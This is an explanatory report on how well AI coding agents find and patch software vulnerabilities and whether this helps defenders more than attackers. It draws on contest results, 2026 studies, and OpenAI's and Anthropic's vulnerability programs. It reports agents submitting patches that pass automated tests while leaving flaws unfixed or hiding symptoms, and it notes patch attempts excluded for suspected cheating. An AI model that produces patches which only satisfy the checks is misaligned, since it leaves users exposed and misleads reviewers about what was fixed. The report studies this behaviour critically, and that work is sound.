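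Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 flaws, and experts judged 20 of those patches (38%) wrong. They rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches (46%).

One of the wrong patches was for Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, files that only point to another file or folder. Suppose Ana unpacks a website into the folder /home/ana/site, and the archive contains a link called "latest" that points to the neighboring folder "v2".

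1. The flaw lets a malicious archive include a link that leads outside Ana's folder, so that unpacking may touch files elsewhere on her computer.
2. A correct patch works out where each link leads and rejects any that lead outside. It leaves the other links as they were.
3. The wrong patch replaced relative links with full paths, so "latest" now points to /home/ana/site/v2.
4. The attack no longer works and the tests pass. But when Ana copies the site to a server, "latest" points to a folder that doesn't exist there.

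Other wrong patches left the flaw in place. Agents often put a fixed limit on the number of times an endless loop could repeat, without correcting the reason it never ended.

The more careful contest systems did better than the two simple agents. Only 16% of Atlantis's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. None of Shellphish's 11 patches were wrong. Fuzzing each patched program for five minutes before submitting may have helped, but 11 patches are too few to be sure.

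### Whether newer models write correct patches

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of newer models and coding tools. The best combination repaired about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. At best, about 20% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong. Because the team reviewed all 630 results by hand, it ran each combination only once. The most common fault among 145 wrong patches was a change to the program's normal behavior. The team also had a model choose among patches from several agents, and its choices were usually at least as good as the best single agent's.

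Another way to judge a patch is to run the tests that the project's maintainers wrote for their own fix. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) did this for 112 past bugs in 84 projects. Xing also represented the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug. One bug made the programming language PHP crash when its range() function received a number and an empty list. A patch that rejects every unusual combination of inputs stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests. But it also rejects a number paired with the text "0", which PHP should accept, and only the maintainers' new test catches this.

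The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases and passed the maintainers' tests in 60.7%. Between Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points and the share passing the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9. The second gain is larger than Le and colleagues suggest when they conclude that models are getting better at hiding symptoms but only marginally better at satisfying maintainers. Some of the patches that failed those tests may also be safe, but based on a different design choice from the maintainers'.

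Another problem with testing on past bugs is that a model may have seen the fixes in training. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of agents' patches on an older benchmark were nearly identical to the developers' own. For their new test, they moved 213 old C and C++ flaws into later versions of the same projects and altered the surrounding code. They also chose flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, which makes the test harder than a random sample would be. They checked each patch with further crashing inputs and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly repaired version.

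The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of cases but fully solved only 59.2%. Raising its budget from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the share fully solved to only 61.5%, so lack of money does not seem to be the obstacle. Shen and colleagues also ran the top three AIxCC systems with 2026 models. Atlantis solved 48.4%, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 42.7% and Theori's RoboDuck 29.6%, all below general coding agents that used the same models. This is partly because the contest teams had built fixed procedures to compensate for weaker models, and those procedures now hinder stronger ones.

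The least favorable results come from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a password-manager company. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws that had become public between March and May 2026, each of which required changes in several places. They varied the instructions, sometimes giving incomplete or incorrect information, and had the same two models grade the patches. After they excluded 400 attempts flagged for possible cheating, 6,080 patches remained. Only 26.0% fully fixed the flaw without materially changing how the program behaved, while 53.9% failed to fix it, added a new flaw, or both.

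1Password's study produced thousands of patches but covered only six flaws, which limits how far its results generalize. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) describes a critical review by Trail of Bits, which found that some of the study's instructions told the agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work. In that review, 86% of the patches examined (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the attack supplied with the flaw. Trail of Bits had a stake in the dispute, since it was OpenAI's partner in a patching project that the 1Password paper criticizes. But 1Password has since accepted, in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, that its constraints may have limited what the agents could produce.

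The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI repairs an ordinary flaw under good conditions. The 86% is too, because a patch can block one known attack and leave other routes to the same flaw open.

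## Whether faster repair helps defenders more than attackers

By late 2026, AI systems were finding flaws and drafting patches much faster than people could review, release and install them. This speed seems to have helped most where software owners searched for flaws themselves and could update quickly. Elsewhere, thousands of findings waited for a fix, while the same advances made attacks easier.

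### The exposure window

The exposure window closes only when the patch is installed on the machines that need it. After a flaw is found, people still have to write, review, release and install the patch. The times below are illustrative, except for the 45 minutes, which was DARPA's average for a patch in AIxCC.

| Step | Patch written by a person | Patch written by a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 7 days | 45 minutes |
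| Reviewing | 14 days | 14 days |
| Releasing | 6 days | 6 days |
| Installing | 40 days | 40 days |
| Total | 67 days | about 60 days |

The machine writes the patch more than 200 times faster but shortens the window by only about a tenth. Halving the installation time would save 20 days, almost three times as much. Real delays may well be longer. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the credit-rating company Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

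But if the later steps take only two days in total, the same machine cuts the window from nine days to about two. Web browsers come closer to this case because they mostly update themselves. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Firefox flaw that OpenAI researchers found with an AI model. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers break into ordinary software. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a working Firefox exploit there.

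Finding bugs faster can also save more time than writing patches faster. If a machine had found Heartbleed within a month of the bug's introduction, it could have cut most of the years that passed before the fix, even if the later steps had taken 60 days.

Both contests tested how well machines could write patches, but neither tested the whole process from finding a flaw to installing its patch. In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, the machines also decided whether to install a patch, but they didn't have to wait for a vendor or persuade customers. In AIxCC, the organizers judged the patches afterwards, and nobody had to release or install them. AIxCC also had no attacker, so it could not show whether a fast patch would have arrived before an attack.

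### Why more discovery could favor either side

In a podcast that DARPA published after the final, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits repeated the old complaint that defenders have to "defend everywhere all the time", while attackers "only have to be right one place at one time". He thought AI had finally given defenders the scale to overcome this disadvantage.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) offers some theoretical support for the view that faster repair helps defenders more. It models attacks that exploit software vulnerabilities and concludes that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at low levels of investment and defenders benefit at high levels.

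A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender each have the same probability *p* of finding any one of them, and they search independently. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the average number of flaws left for the attacker to use is:

**100 × p × (1 − p)**

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side searches independently. If each finds 10% of them, the attacker can use about 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Better search tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, because the number of flaws is finite and the defender eventually finds nearly all of them.

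However, an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed. Even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one such flaw. That chance falls to about 10% only when both find 99.9%.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the defender fixes everything. If it fixes only a share *f* of the flaws it finds, the attacker can use:

**100 × p × (1 − f × p)**

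If *f* is less than one half, this number keeps rising as *p* rises to 100%. Defenders who fix fewer than half of the flaws they find would therefore lose ground whenever both sides' search tools improved.

A defender could reply that this is too pessimistic because real defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first. The two sides' searches also overlap, especially if they use similar models, so the defender is more likely to have found a flaw that the attacker finds than an average flaw.

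Defenders have other advantages that the example omits. A company that keeps its source code private can search it while attackers have only the binary. Any developer can scan new code before releasing it. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI found three of these and Chrome's developers fixed them within days of their introduction, so attackers had little time to use them.

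But a published patch also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then look for computers still running the old one. The machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge final faced the same risk whenever they installed a patch. Releasing patches faster may therefore put people who install them slowly at greater risk. Defenders reply that withholding a patch would leave everyone exposed to anyone who found the flaw independently.

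### What became of the AIxCC systems

DARPA shared the cost of AIxCC with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Winchell said in the podcast that the extra $1.4 million for putting the systems to use would come in $10,000 steps, up to $200,000 per team, as the teams began fixing critical infrastructure software. This money rewards some of the work the contest left out, but it equals only about 5% of the contest's prize fund.

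Only one of the 18 zero-days that DARPA first announced had a confirmed fix when ARPA-H published *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, shortly after the final. Maintainers had found and patched that flaw independently. The teams were still disclosing the flaws to maintainers, and ARPA-H did not report that maintainers had accepted any of the teams' own patches.

DARPA and ARPA-H did not name a maintainer who had adopted one of the systems, though it was probably too early to expect that. Trail of Bits had released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. The OSS-CRS project later got Atlantis working outside the contest's cloud, which removed one obstacle to using it.

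In June 2026, Trail of Bits joined OpenAI in Patch the Planet, a program to help open-source maintainers. Its engineers used newer tools, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and a security model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. By the time of OpenAI's announcement, they had found hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches across 19 projects. They also used the model to build a fuzzing setup covering dozens of entry points in less than a day, which Trail of Bits estimated would normally take at least several weeks. This is some evidence that AI can also prepare software for fuzzing, whereas in AIxCC the organizers had supplied the harnesses.

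The engineers checked every finding before a maintainer saw it. OpenAI said the checks were necessary because its models also produce many false positives, which add to maintainers' backlogs. Patch the Planet supports DARPA's view that the contest's skills would be useful in real software, but experts did work that a cyber reasoning system was supposed to do alone.

### Nearly a thousand flaws in Linux

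In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of a much larger test on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a single run validated 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them at an API cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. Each vulnerability would let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it.

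Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes the stages, and a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), gives the numbers:

1. Scout agents chose 5,034 areas of code to examine, about 2.8 million lines in all.
2. Analyst agents read them and flagged 2,308 possible flaws.
3. Triage agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724.
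4. Exploit agents built working attacks for 948 distinct flaws.
5. The system drafted patches for people to review.

OpenAI generated candidate patches for 948 flaws, so Leong overstates the result by writing that OpenAI "found and fixed" them. A maintainer still has to decide whether each patch is correct, and AI-written patches often stop an attack without properly repairing the flaw. OpenAI reports that maintainers are moving quickly, but the 948 figure does not show how many patches have been merged into Linux.

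The run also bears out EFF's worry about tools that automate attacks instead of stopping at a crash. OpenAI's system built attacks because a working attack is good evidence that a flaw is serious. An attacker with a similar system could skip the patching and would need only one of the 948 flaws. However, these flaws are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine, and OpenAI used an unreleased model.

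It is hard to tell how close this brings Linux to running out of flaws. The areas examined made up only about 7% of the kernel. If the rest had flaws at the same rate, it would contain more than 12,000 others of this kind, but that is probably an overestimate because the scouts had picked the most promising code. Better models also increase the number of flaws that anyone can find. In June, OpenAI reported searching more than 30 million lines of the kernel and automatically producing just 24 exploits of this type, though some of the increase since then may come from a more thorough search.

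Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that Linux maintainers already felt "completely overwhelmed". But the vulnerability count overstates the problem, since TechSpot notes that the vast majority of the recorded flaws are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. Maintainers had also deleted a batch of old drivers, which removed the flaws in them without the need to patch each one.

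Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the worst of the patch flood "may be behind us", according to a summary by The Register that Slashdot quotes in *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). That would fit a finite stock of bugs, but it would be safer to wait for several quieter releases before concluding that the stock is shrinking, particularly as OpenAI had published its results only days earlier.

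### Reports that wait for a fix

Anthropic's Project Glasswing offers better evidence on what happens after flaws are found. The company launched it in April 2026 to let selected organizations use its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of them.

On 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which 5,276 remained after the security firm VulnCheck excluded duplicates and withdrawn findings (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and received reports of another 4,866, and Anthropic had yet to report the other 193. In the eight weeks before the update, Anthropic's total findings grew by 11,813, while its recorded fixes grew by 15 (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming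 Findings*).

Anthropic had not replied to Infosecurity Magazine when Poireault's article appeared. But a month earlier, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". By then it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. This bottleneck explains why so many candidates never reached a maintainer, but not why 4,866 reported flaws had no recorded fix.

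Some of VulnCheck's criticism is too harsh. It compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that these are candidates generated by a model. Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. It would be fairer to compare the fixes with the 5,083 flaws that maintainers knew about, about 4% of which had been fixed. Anthropic had also published most of the ledger's entries since early September, so many maintainers may have had little time to fix them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

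The ledger probably undercounts open-source fixes too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported on 30 November that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 projects, or about 12%. The jump from 217 may be due more to a different way of counting than to a sudden increase in repairs.

In the earlier example, better search starts to help the defender when it fixes half of the flaws it finds, and even 12% is far below that. If both sides found 90% of a program's 100 flaws and the defender fixed 12% of those it found, the attacker could use about 80. If the defender fixed all of those it found, the attacker could use only 9. The share fixed may rise as maintainers work through their reports, so the defender's position could improve a lot without any advance in AI.

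More reports won't help if maintainers spend their time rejecting them. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's reviewers had confirmed 94% of the candidates they checked, which suggests that human review makes a large difference, although curl may not be typical. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything.

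Duplicate findings are another reason to repair flaws quickly. The ledger lists 1,654 of them, and VulnCheck warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. An attacker could also find it first. But if different searchers keep finding the same flaws, each repair is more likely to remove one that an attacker would have found.

The repair record looks better when the people searching for flaws own the code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to OpenAI, users of its Codex Security tool had logged more than 500,000 findings as fixed since March (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws*). Both figures come from the companies themselves, and a finding may be trivial. Still, an owner can approve a change without waiting for a volunteer to read the report.

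From January 2027, Anthropic plans to put more pressure on maintainers by allowing 30 days before technical details of serious flaws become public. In the illustrative example, a machine-written patch would be ready after about 20 days, but installation would take another 40. Users could therefore spend up to 30 days exposed to attackers who had the details. The argument for the deadline is that maintainers may otherwise leave a flaw unfixed for much longer.

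### Exploited flaws and attacking skill

VulnCheck counted 93,450 vulnerabilities published in the main public catalog from January to 9 November 2026, almost twice the roughly 48,000 published in all of 2025.

The effect on users depends on how many of the flaws attackers exploit. If the exploited share stays steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. For example, if attackers exploit 1.4% of published flaws, a figure chosen only for illustration, they exploit 700 out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. If AI merely added flaws that no attacker wanted, the number exploited would stay at 700 and the share would fall by about half.

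Even if the number of exploited flaws doubled, attackers would not necessarily break into twice as many computers. They may use new flaws in place of old ones, and a single flaw can affect one company or millions of people. Attackers may also have little use for the flaws that defenders find with AI. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published vulnerabilities and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. The sample is small, and attackers may not have had time to use the newest flaws, but it gives little support to the fear that mass discovery by defenders mainly supplies attackers with targets.

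Attackers' potential skill has also grown. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range built by the British government's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. Beating one is much closer to what an intruder does than finding and repairing flaws in source code, which is all AIxCC measured.

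Success on a cyber range does not prove that a model could successfully attack a real company, and defenders can use the same models to test their own networks. AI companies also try to give defenders a head start. According to Mascellino, OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders and monitors how they use it. A hospital that takes three months to install a patch will benefit from that head start only if attackers need more than three months to get a comparable model.
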